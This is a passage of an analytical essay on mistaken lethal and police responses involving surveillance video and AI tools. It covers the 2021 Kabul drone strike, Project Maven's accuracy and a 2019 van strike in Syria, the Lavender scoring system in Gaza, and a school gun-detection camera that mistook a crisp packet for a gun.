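The strike team did not know that one of Ahmadi's stops was the office of an aid organisation. Recognising the office would have given them another possible explanation for the bags and the passengers, though it would not have proved him innocent. Krebs, who read the 66 partly redacted pages that Central Command released in 2023, found no record of any attempt to check the car's number plate or identify its driver.

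One person told investigators that after the team had approval to fire, a new report indicated that the target would delay the attack until the next day. This removed the reason for firing at once, though it didn't clear Ahmadi. The team went ahead because they had the car in view and did not want to lose it.

There were also signs of children. Trees and an overhanging roof hid part of the courtyard, and one analyst saw movement from the house but had no time to react. Said told reporters that a child was visible two minutes before launch, though only to someone looking hard for one. According to Just Security, he later told the New York Times that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before launch. The same article cites press reports that CIA analysts elsewhere had seen signs of children but could not get a warning through in time. The drone teams could send the strike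 cell extra context only by secure chat.

General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack a "righteous strike" three days later. The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, after the New York Times and the Washington Post published their own investigations. Said then interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He found no violation of law and blamed confirmation bias, errors in execution and poor communication. Human Rights Watch (2021) disputed the legal finding, arguing that the team had not taken all feasible steps to avoid the harm, as the laws of war require.

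Confirmation bias explains why the analysts saw a threat in each act, but not why nobody was assigned to argue that there was none. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Said recommended such a check, in which someone would ask of the video "what else could it be?" In Kabul, that person could have asked what the jugs would look like if they held water, but would have struggled to answer with only the video and the same intelligence. The number plate and a list of aid offices would have given an independent reviewer more evidence to check.

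### Why live video is persuasive

Krebs argues that aerial video seems objective but is selective. The camera covers a limited area for a limited time. Infrared shows warm bodies in the dark but not colours, such as the red cross on a hospital, and many sensors record no sound. From above, people of different ages can look much alike. Nothing on the screen marks these gaps, so viewers fill them with what they expect and feel that they have seen it for themselves. Someone reading a report that five men "appear to be carrying rockets" may ask how the writer knows, but someone watching live video may feel that they already have the answer.

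An experiment with emergency managers gives this argument some support. In *Seeing is believing*, McGuirl, Sarter and Woods (2008) studied how live images affect these managers' decisions. The journal version, *Effects of Real-time Imaging on Decision-Making in a Simulated Incident Command Task*, describes eight incident commanders who managed a simulated disaster using a simulated drone video feed and more traditional sources of information. Nearly all of them missed important changes that the other sources showed but the video did not. They also searched less widely and cross-checked less. The sample was very small, and none of the commanders was deciding whether to attack anyone, but missing facts that were off camera is close to what happened at the al-Samouni house.

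Krebs also cites an experiment by Oron-Gilad and Parmet in which some participants on a patrol task had video from an unmanned ground vehicle added to their display. These participants took longer to get their bearings and respond to threats, and they reported a heavier workload.

Researchers at the FAA, the US aviation regulator, flew drones during live aircraft firefighting exercises and found that the video gave commanders a significantly better grasp of the situation. This is consistent with the case against relying on video in targeting, because much of what a fire commander needs to know is visible from the air, whereas an analyst in Kabul needed to know what was in a closed container and what the driver intended.

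### Whether watching for longer helps

Military officials argue that longer observation prevents mistaken strikes. McKenzie told reporters at the CENTCOM briefing that the threat to the airport had left no time to establish a "pattern of life", a person's normal routine. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a typical counterterrorism strike draws on information gathered over days. The argument is plausible, because a week of video might have shown Ahmadi making the same trips to the same office and taking water home in the evening.

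Eight hours of watching made the Kabul team more confident in a mistake. More footage helps if it could contain evidence against the suspicion and someone is looking for that evidence. Otherwise, it gives analysts more ambiguous acts to misread. If analysts start with a 1% suspicion and treat each uninformative observation as twice as likely to come from a bomber as from anyone else, five observations raise the suspicion to 24%. Ten raise it to 91%.

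McKenzie gave no figures for strikes that longer observation had prevented. The former official in Just Security, although very critical of the Kabul strike, had watched countless hours of drone footage and was impressed by how operators acted against threats without harming civilians. This testimony is informed but doesn't include a count of such cases. Krebs does not claim that armies would decide better without video, and she acknowledges that a study of errors leaves out the successes. A strike that an operator calls off after spotting a child may leave no public record, whereas one that kills a family may be investigated.

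Figures that seem to show the opposite are no easier to interpret. According to a leaked document cited by The Intercept, nearly nine in ten of the people killed by airstrikes during five months of one US operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. That figure doesn't show how many of those people were civilians, or how long anyone had watched before the strikes. Testing the officials' claim would require records of both the strikes that crews carried out and those they called off, including the hours of observation before each decision.

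## Project Maven in Syria and Somalia

By 2017, American drones were recording more video than analysts had time to watch. The Pentagon launched Project Maven that year so that software could search the footage for people and vehicles. Much of what the public knows about Maven, including its use in Syria and Somalia, comes from the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Her book about the project, excerpted in Breaking Defense (2026), describes thousands of hours of video and a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, who wanted AI to be central to how America fights.

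The first tools only detected and classified objects. Developers trained them on pictures that people had labelled, at least 4 million according to an encyclopedia article, *Project Maven*. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Manson compared the result to a demonstration in which labels such as "motorbike", "basket" and "marketplace" pop up over a James Bond motorcycle chase. The tools would detect the pickup truck on the country road and label it as a truck, but whoever was watching would still have to decide whether it was a threat.

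Google was an early partner but pulled out after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, as Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) recounts. Palantir, a data company, took over. Its Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite pictures, radar and intercepted signals on one display, where yellow outlines mark potential targets and blue ones mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. It can also send a person's decision to fire directly to a weapon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program found a decommissioned tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. On a real battlefield, it would be correct to label a decommissioned tank a "tank" even though it posed no threat.

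A yellow outline therefore means that a person or a software rule has marked the vehicle as possibly worth attacking, but the colour alone does not show why.

### What the accuracy figures measured

In an interview carried by Texas Public Radio (2026), Manson described early Maven operators who were furious at its errors, such as mistaking a cloud for a bus, and stopped using the software. According to a Lawfare review of her book, one group of special operators disconnected it but later found, with a contractor's help, that it could sometimes be useful. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human viewer had missed.

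More than half of Maven's detections were still wrong. That may be tolerable if each wrong detection only makes a viewer glance at an empty bush. The software also detected a farmer walking across a field when US forces were about to strike, so a detection might save a civilian as well as endanger one.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Military Times' summary, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Other outlets that quoted Bloomberg gave the figures for the narrower task of recognising a tank, which soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could do 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or as little as 30% on a snowy day.

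If the task was to recognise tanks, these figures are hit rates. They don't include how often Maven labelled something else as a tank, so they don't measure its precision. They also don't measure how well Maven or the soldiers could tell whether a tank was a threat.

Maven was also more useful than the comparison with people may suggest. It was meant to search video that nobody was going to watch, and finding 60% of the tanks there is better than finding none. Software and people may also miss different things. If their errors were independent, both would miss a tank only 0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since snow and camouflage make tanks harder for both to see.

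Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports Manson's finding that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. These figures describe earlier software than the figure for snow does. A system may also report high confidence when it is performing poorly. Military Times cites an experimental Air Force targeting program that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, while rating its own confidence at 90%.

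Military Times was still quoting the Bloomberg figures in 2026, when the Pentagon was extending Maven to every branch of the armed forces and using it in the war against Iran. Those figures describe the software as it was in 2024 or earlier. If the Pentagon has newer results, it has not made them widely known.

### The van near Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha, where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, was hiding. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept that draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and maimed their friend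 Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says the three were farm workers on their way home from an olive press.

On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle that the people had overlooked. The judgement that the vehicle was a threat came afterwards and depended on how its driver behaved. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs this from a confidential Pentagon report that NPR sued to obtain.

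At 11:26 pm, troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just engaged enemy fighters. It turned towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead. The troops watched it drive 165 metres along the road and did nothing to ward it off. At 11:27, an aircraft fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of the van. The van kept going, and the aircraft hit it.

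The military took the failure to stop as evidence of hostile intent. In NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020), a Central Command spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, argued that a driver with no business there would normally have stopped and turned round, but this one accelerated. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. Dana Pittard, a retired general who thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves, said that a driver's natural response to a shot fired in the dark might be to accelerate. If innocent and hostile drivers would both keep going, the failure to stop was no better evidence of a threat than carrying bags was in Kabul.

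At 15 miles an hour, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres before the warning shots. An earlier warning would have given the driver more time to stop and helped the troops judge his intentions. US forces had fired two volleys near the village at the start of the operation to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat says he and his friends saw no such warning.

Events after the first hit made the men seem more dangerous. A pilot saw secondary explosions and concluded that the van was carrying weapons. The men ran towards the compound without raising their hands, and the helicopter fired again. Urban said that they would not have seemed threatening if they had run the other way. However, Thomas Gregory, an academic who reviewed hundreds of reports of US forces targeting Iraqi civilians, told NPR of cases in which soldiers assumed that people running away from an attack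 were escaping fighters. Running in either direction can therefore count against civilians, which makes it hard for them to show that they are harmless.

Pentagon investigators later could not determine what had exploded. A US official had also said at first that, according to initial reports, the van had fired on the helicopters, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that no shots had come from the van.

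Central Command nevertheless rejected the claim that civilians had died. In 2020 it classified the men as enemy combatants, although it had found no evidence that they had weapons. It called its use of force "appropriate, necessary and proportionately scaled". An analyst who worked on the assessment recommended a top-secret annex with any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command said in 2023 that it had no record of anyone producing one. Its investigators had not interviewed Barakat or the dead men's families. NPR reported in 2024 that a second review was nearly finished, but Shabibi writes that the Pentagon never released the results.

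On the public evidence, the men were probably civilians. Relatives told NPR that the cousins ran a van service, while Barakat called them farm workers. They may have done both. The Zomia Center, which represents Barakat, has receipts showing that he was taking olives to a press in the days before the raid. The case that the men were fighters depends on what they did during a few minutes near a battle, mostly while under fire.

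Maven's role is harder to establish. NPR's accounts of the Pentagon documents describe troops seeing the van and do not mention Maven. General McKenzie, who commanded the raid, called the van "one of the vehicles" that had displayed hostile intent, so there may have been others. The claim that Maven detected Barakat's van therefore depends on Shabibi's account of what Manson found. If that account is right, the software alerted people to the van, and they misjudged it. Without the alert, the van might have passed unharmed, or it might have surprised the soldiers on the ground, who might have fired on it themselves.

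### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase where US special forces were stationed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before its arrival with the two years after. The figures come from Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, and Bot Mutiny gives the counts. The last row is deaths divided by strikes.

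| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19.

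Even the rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven to one in five, could be due to chance. Those shares represent about nine of the earlier strikes and about 31 of the later ones. If the underlying risk had stayed the same and the strikes were independent, a gap at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes also changed. According to Informed Comment (2018), reports in March 2017 revealed that the Trump administration had exempted parts of Somalia from Obama-era rules meant to protect civilians. Those rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The "before" period therefore combines about 15 months under strict rules with nine months under looser ones, while the "after" period is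 entirely under the looser rules. Strikes and civilian deaths might well have risen even if Maven had never arrived. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty International blamed the broader mandate for creating the conditions in which three civilian men died on 12 November 2017, before Maven reached the country.

Official figures show strikes rising from 2017 to 2019. US Africa Command counted 35 in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) gives 63 for 2019. The official total for 2018 and 2019 is therefore 110, well below Airwars' 153 for almost the same period.

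Part of the difference comes from strikes that the United States has not acknowledged. *Appendix A* (2023), an analysis of Airwars data, lists 329 likely US airstrikes in Somalia, of which Africa Command claimed 245. Another country's forces may have carried out some of the others. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis of 74 airstrikes between January 2016 and October 2017, only 14 of which were "US supported".

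The number of deaths is uncertain too. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (February 2020) gave Airwars' minimum for all US actions in Somalia since 2007 as 71. The minimums in the new comparison add up to 104 for just four of those years. Airwars may have found more cases since or counted them differently. Later research would distort the comparison if it found more deaths from one period than from the other. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* archive also includes a January 2018 raid in which gunfire, reportedly from Somali soldiers, killed four or five children and a teacher. If these deaths are among the 79, they are not evidence about the effect of AI on airstrikes.

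Africa Command's own count is no more reliable. The command had acknowledged only two civilian deaths by February 2020, and it denied for a year that an April 2018 strike had killed civilians before admitting it. It argues that al-Shabaab, the armed group it is fighting, has used doctored footage and forced local people to make false claims. The official count may omit some deaths, and outside monitors may also have received some false reports.

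The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Special operators disconnected the early software, so its arrival at a base does not show that anyone there relied on it. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise and that it is "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role from the available cases.

The Somali figures therefore do not show that AI raised civilian harm, but they give no sign that it lowered harm either, which is a problem for anyone who cites greater precision as an established benefit. Palantir told the journalists that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the published parts of its reply include no figures. Looser rules could have hidden any improvement, so Maven might still have prevented some deaths. To find out, researchers would need to compare strikes with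 and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules.

Such a comparison would also have to account for the number of strikes, since Maven could raise civilian deaths without making strikes less accurate. The project aimed to find more targets and speed up decisions about them. If software helped commanders carry out twice as many strikes on real fighters, civilian deaths would double even if the average strike killed the same number of civilians as before. The larger number of strikes in Somalia would fit this pattern, but looser rules could also have caused the increase.

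## Lavender and the scoring of people in Gaza

Lavender, a system that the Israeli military (IDF) has used in Gaza, works from records about people, such as whom they call, which group chats they belong to and how often they change phones, rather than from pictures of objects, as Project Maven's early software did. The fullest public account is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. It quotes intelligence officers who say the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that the army relied on these ratings to choose whom to bomb in the first weeks after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The IDF denies this and calls Lavender a database.

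### Scoring by resemblance

Software can only estimate whether a phone's owner belongs to an armed group, based on how closely the person's records resemble those of people already thought to be members. No phone record shows membership in the way that a picture can show whether a vehicle is a truck.

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 talk in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, presented a tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the military first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology, positive-unlabeled learning. Designers start with a list of known or suspected members of an organisation, the "positives". Everyone else is unlabeled, including undiscovered members and people with no connection to the organisation. The software finds features that are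 more common among people on the list than among everyone else, then scores everybody on those features.

In its textbook form, the method assumes that the known members are a random sample of all members. For any group of people with the same features, it follows that

share of the group already on the list = share of all members already found × share of the group who are members

Suppose 5% of the people with a certain pattern of contacts are on the list, and intelligence has found one in four of all members. Then 20% of the people with that pattern are members. The estimate fails if the list includes people who aren't members, or if some kinds of member are easier to find than others. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, yet most of the people Lavender marked were supposedly junior. If most people on the list were commanders,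 it would have been a poor guide to junior operatives' phone records.

The features are weak evidence. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phones or addresses, or appeared in Hamas files. War makes some of these signs nearly useless. For example, if 30% of members and 3% of other people often changed address before the war (these figures are invented), frequent moves would multiply the odds of membership by ten. Once bombing has driven 90% of both groups from their homes, moving no longer helps distinguish members from other people, but a system that kept the pre-war weight would raise the score of almost everyone. The IDF says it regularly updates and verifies Lavender's data, but this would solve the problem only if it also revised the weights.

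### People, buildings and family homes

Lavender marked people, while Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marked buildings and other structures. Human Rights Watch, citing press reports, says Gospel's targets included tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacked to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", used phone locations to alert officers when a marked person entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function.

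Some of the software behind Gospel was ordinary image recognition. The Post describes a program that searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. An analyst can check the photograph for the fabric. But a family home became a target because of who lived in it, so misjudging a person meant misjudging the building too. The Post also reported that estimates from Lavender and other programs fed into Gospel.

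Both tools were meant to produce targets faster. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the IDF, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. Ynet's *The first AI war?* cites foreign reports that Israel has since used Gospel and Lavender in the war with Iran.

### The officers' claims and the military's denial

Six unnamed intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the army changed its policy after 7 October. In earlier wars, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their family homes, and analysts had manually checked each commander's role, found his address and confirmed that he was there. The army now made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, and the list grew from dozens of people to tens of thousands. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender. They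 found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army approved general use of the list.

The IDF has replied in detail twice. In an April 2024 statement, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. In a longer account (IDF, 2024), which it has since updated, it calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that links existing intelligence about operatives. It also says its procedures forbid analysts to treat someone as a target solely because he is in the database.

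| Claim | Who made it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four of the six officers | Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack |
| A reviewer spent about 20 seconds on a name and checked only that the person was male | B. gave the time; other officers also described the male-only check | An analyst must examine each target independently |
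| On days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores | B. | Commanders assess each strike individually |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One person who worked with the team that trained Lavender | The IDF uses no AI system that predicts who is a terrorist |

All four claims rest on anonymous testimony. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge such reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

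Firmer evidence that the military had a tool of this kind comes from film and slides of the 2023 talk, which +972 obtained. In the talk, the Unit 8200 officer said his team ranked the results and set the threshold, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist, unless the tool he described was not Lavender and the military had stopped using it.

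On the other points, both sides could be telling the truth, because the IDF describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a similar analysis, Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which argues that Lavender was designed to store intelligence about persons of interest but that officers may have used it to validate targets.

The officers' accounts are also not fully consistent. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved the list about two weeks into the war, and another officer said it was a few weeks before everyone on the list went into the tracking software. If E. is right, the army may have attacked far fewer people from the list than the 37,000 figure suggests.

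### How long anyone looked

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymously. They said that vetting a target from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but the military cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at times the only required check was that the target was male.

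Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation to argue that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". They read the use of Lavender as reflecting the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. The Post's reporting supports their point about commanders better than their doubts about the early reports. Five-hour reviews show that not every review took 20 seconds, but 20 seconds would have been enough where the only check was whether a voice on the phone belonged to a man.

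Short reviews may have followed from the confidence level. If a commander decides that a 90% chance of being right is good enough, a reviewer has little reason to spend longer on a name. One officer told +972 that even when they did not know whether the machine was right about a person, they knew that "statistically it's fine". This differs from automation bias because the officers believed they knew the error rate, and the army had accepted it.

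Senior commanders may not have known when they were relying on software. According to the Post, their daily intelligence reports did not distinguish findings by algorithms from findings by people, although an individual analyst could look up the source. An internal audit had found that some of the military's Arabic-language software misunderstood slang. For example, Hamas operatives used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not tell those conversations from conversations about fruit. A commander who read the resulting report would have had no particular reason to suspect such an error.

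### What a 10% error rate means

If one in ten names on the list of 37,000 was wrong, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At the same error rate, the old list of a few dozen commanders would have had a few wrong names.

The sample size is a minor source of doubt. If officers checked 300 names and found 90% correct, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, which corresponds to roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names on the whole list.

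The 90% figure is a precision, the share of marked people who were in fact members, so it already accounts for the base rate. It is also surprisingly high. Assuming, for illustration, that 40,000 of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents were members, 3,700 false alarms would mean that Lavender wrongly marked only about one in 600 non-members. That would be impressive for a system that relied on group chats and changes of address, which is a reason to ask how the officers checked the sample.

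The male-only check would have removed few of the errors. Even if half of the 3,700 had been women, 1,850 men would have remained. B. said that the most common mistake arose when a militant gave his phone to his son, his brother or another man. A man's voice on the line would then have seemed to confirm the target. The officers also mentioned mistakes over militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname, many of whom would have been men.

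Nobody has reported how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, so the number of deaths cannot be estimated from the number of wrong names. The attacks would also have killed people who were not on the list, since the officers said the army usually struck people at home. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. If Lavender was wrong about the operative, all eleven people in the house were civilians.

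B. defended the statistical approach by saying he trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is a serious argument, because the realistic alternative in October 2023 was an analyst who was upset and short of time. Testing it would require the error rate of human analysts under the same pressure. Even if Lavender made fewer errors than they did, that would justify using its scores to decide whom to investigate first, but not dropping the investigation, which could have caught some of the remaining errors.

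### Lowering the threshold

A precision of 90% applies only to the threshold where someone measured it. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number kept changing with "where you set the bar". Suppose officers had drawn their sample when the list held 20,000 names, 2,000 of them wrong. A lower threshold then added 17,000 people with weaker evidence against them, and 60% of these were members. The full list would have 8,800 wrong names, or 24%, though everyone involved might still quote a 10% error rate. A reviewer working through the new names would face an error rate of 40%.

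According to B., the demand for targets helped to set the threshold. His superiors shouted for more targets, and on days when too few people had high enough scores, the army attacked people with lower ones. By his account, a resident of Gaza could become a target without any change in his behaviour or score, because the army had run out of people with higher scores.

Sylvia (2025) argues that the choice of threshold can determine how well a whole campaign distinguishes fighters from civilians. A high threshold reduces deaths from misidentification if the system is accurate, but a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. Sylvia concludes from the available reports that the IDF used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot establish exactly what the systems do.

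Such choices did not always reach senior commanders. One officer told +972 that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said in retrospect it seemed like a serious decision.

The army also used a threshold to help decide whether a building was empty enough to bomb. A soldier told the Post that his unit had estimated occupancy for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by counting the phones connected to a nearby mast and dividing by the number of people thought to live in the district. At 25% or less, the software showed a green light, and the case could go to a commander. The soldier objected that the method ignored children without phones and phones that were off or out of power. For example, if all 1,000 people in a district were at home, but half were children without phones and half of the adults' phones were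 dead, only 250 phones would connect to the mast and the software would show a green light.

### Who counts as a member

The same list can have very different error rates depending on what counts as an error. The check of the sample reportedly measured whether people were affiliated with Hamas, while the targets were supposed to be members of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, including its police, so a person could be affiliated with it without belonging to the military wing. +972 treats affiliation and military membership as the same when it says the other 10% were not members of the military wing.

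Suppose that 33,300 of the 37,000 people did have some affiliation with Hamas, but one in five of these were police officers, civil defence workers or other employees with no military role. If the definition is narrowed to people with a military role, the same list contains another 6,660 wrong names on top of the original 3,700, for a total of 10,360, or 28% of the list.

According to B., the definition of a Hamas operative changed during the war, and when the army broadened it, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence staff, who in his view did not really endanger soldiers. Another officer asked whether someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or who had left it, counted as an operative. The soldier who spoke to the Post described a related problem with the facial-recognition software that matched people in their homes to pictures of Hamas members. The matches seemed accurate,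 but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that the people were still active in Hamas.

### Labels made from suspicion

Mistakes in the list of known members used to train Lavender can carry over into its scores. A person who worked with Lavender's training team said that the data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely.

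Suppose a training list has 1,000 names, 100 of which belong to civil defence workers. These workers share group chats, call the same dispatchers and answer their phones at night. Because these habits are more common on the list than in the general population, the software adds points for them. Every other civil defence worker in Gaza then gets a higher score, including those no analyst suspected. The loose decision to include 100 workers therefore affects thousands of people, and reviewers cannot detect the error by checking whether a target is male.

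Human Rights Watch raises the same concern about the definitions in Israeli military law. In the West Bank, the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups and detained people merely for belonging to banned groups. Human Rights Watch does not claim to know whether Lavender's designers used such broad definitions. If they did, the software would treat a human rights worker's contacts as signs of militancy.

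The errors could also grow over time if analysts added the people Lavender marked to the list of known members and retrained the system on that list, because each wrong name would make similar people look more suspicious in the next round. None of the officers said that this happened. The officers who checked the sample of several hundred names may also have missed errors. If they consulted the same files that had supplied the training labels, they would have confirmed a civil defence worker as a Hamas operative because the files already listed him as one. Their 90% figure would then partly measure how closely Lavender's results matched earlier suspicions.

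## A gun-detection camera at a school near Baltimore

On 20 October 2025, police with drawn guns handcuffed 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, because a camera system had mistaken his crisp packet for a gun. Three officials had looked at the picture, caught the mistake within two minutes and cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. In Gaza, by contrast, reviews were sometimes too brief to catch a mistake, according to the intelligence officers who described Lavender.

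The system, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, searches images from a school's existing cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) describes the intended procedure. Trained staff in the school system's central safety office review each alert, then either validate it and notify the police or cancel it. Other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

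The software misclassified a crisp packet as a gun. An Omnilert spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated, put more weight on the position and angle of Allen's hand. The two explanations are compatible if the software uses posture as a cue. In a press release about another Maryland school district, Omnilert says its product recognises both a gun and "the physical behavior consistent with gun violence", which a teenager holding a snack near his hip can apparently resemble.

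### Nineteen minutes

The times below come from the school system, except for the 7:21 dispatch time, which comes from a lawsuit that Allen and three other students filed in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* summarises their complaint, which no court has yet ruled on.

| Time (pm) | Event | Minutes after the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 | Omnilert sends out the alert | – |
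| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety managers and a police sergeant review the picture and cancel the alert | 0 |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct | 11 |
| 7:21 | The police send officers | 15 |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, expecting "a suspicious person with a weapon" | 17 |

According to the complaint, at least six police cars came. Officers ordered Allen and three friends to kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. The friends did not appear in the alert picture, according to Infobae's account of the suit, *Una IA confundió una bolsa de papas fritas con un arma* (2026). The police found no gun. One officer allegedly thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

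### How the correction got lost

The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, reports the inspector general's explanation of why the principal didn't notice the cancellation sooner. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The cancellation came as a separate text. The inspector general thought that someone using a phone to zoom in on a student's hand could easily overlook it. The principal said she noticed it only after the police told her the school grounds were clear.

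The students' lawyers describe her role differently. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports that the suit accuses her of overriding the cancellation, which would mean she knew of the reviewers' decision and disagreed with it. IBTimes UK's summary of the same complaint says only that she did not acknowledge the notice, which is closer to the inspector general's version. Although the inspector general relied partly on her own account, an overlooked text is the simpler explanation.

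The messaging system made such an oversight likely because cancelling the alert did not withdraw the first message. The principal could still open it and watch the video more than ten minutes later. If the link had opened a page marked "cancelled", she would have known at once.

It was also unrealistic to send her the picture only for awareness. A principal who sees what looks like a gun outside her school will want to call the police, and few people would blame her if the gun were real. The school system expected her to leave that decision to the safety office, but the inspector general could not confirm that she or other administrators had received the in-person training the school system described, because there were no attendance records.

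Her call meant that the report reached the precinct separately from the alert that the reviewers had cancelled. The precinct heard about a person with a weapon from a police officer, and probably had no reason to connect this with a notice that ten colleagues had received. One of the three people who cancelled the alert was a county police sergeant, so someone in the department had correctly judged it to be false, but the officers on their way to the school did not know this.

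The report may also have become more certain as it was passed on. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, says that the principal told the school's officer the object "might not" be a weapon. If that is correct, her doubt had been lost by the time officers set out to find an armed person. The call could easily have sounded like an eyewitness report, although everyone in the chain was relying on the same video. The two Patriot batteries that identified an F/A-18 as a missile had similarly seemed to agree independently.

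The correct review at Kenwood used no independent evidence either. The three officials looked at the same picture the software had analysed and saw a bag of crisps. The picture was enough because they had to identify an object, which a person can often do from a picture. In Kabul, by contrast, the analysts could not have determined what Zemari Ahmadi intended by looking more closely at his car. Kenwood also had better evidence nearby, because Allen's football coach had given him the crisps, according to the complaint. The complaint also alleges that the responding officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns.

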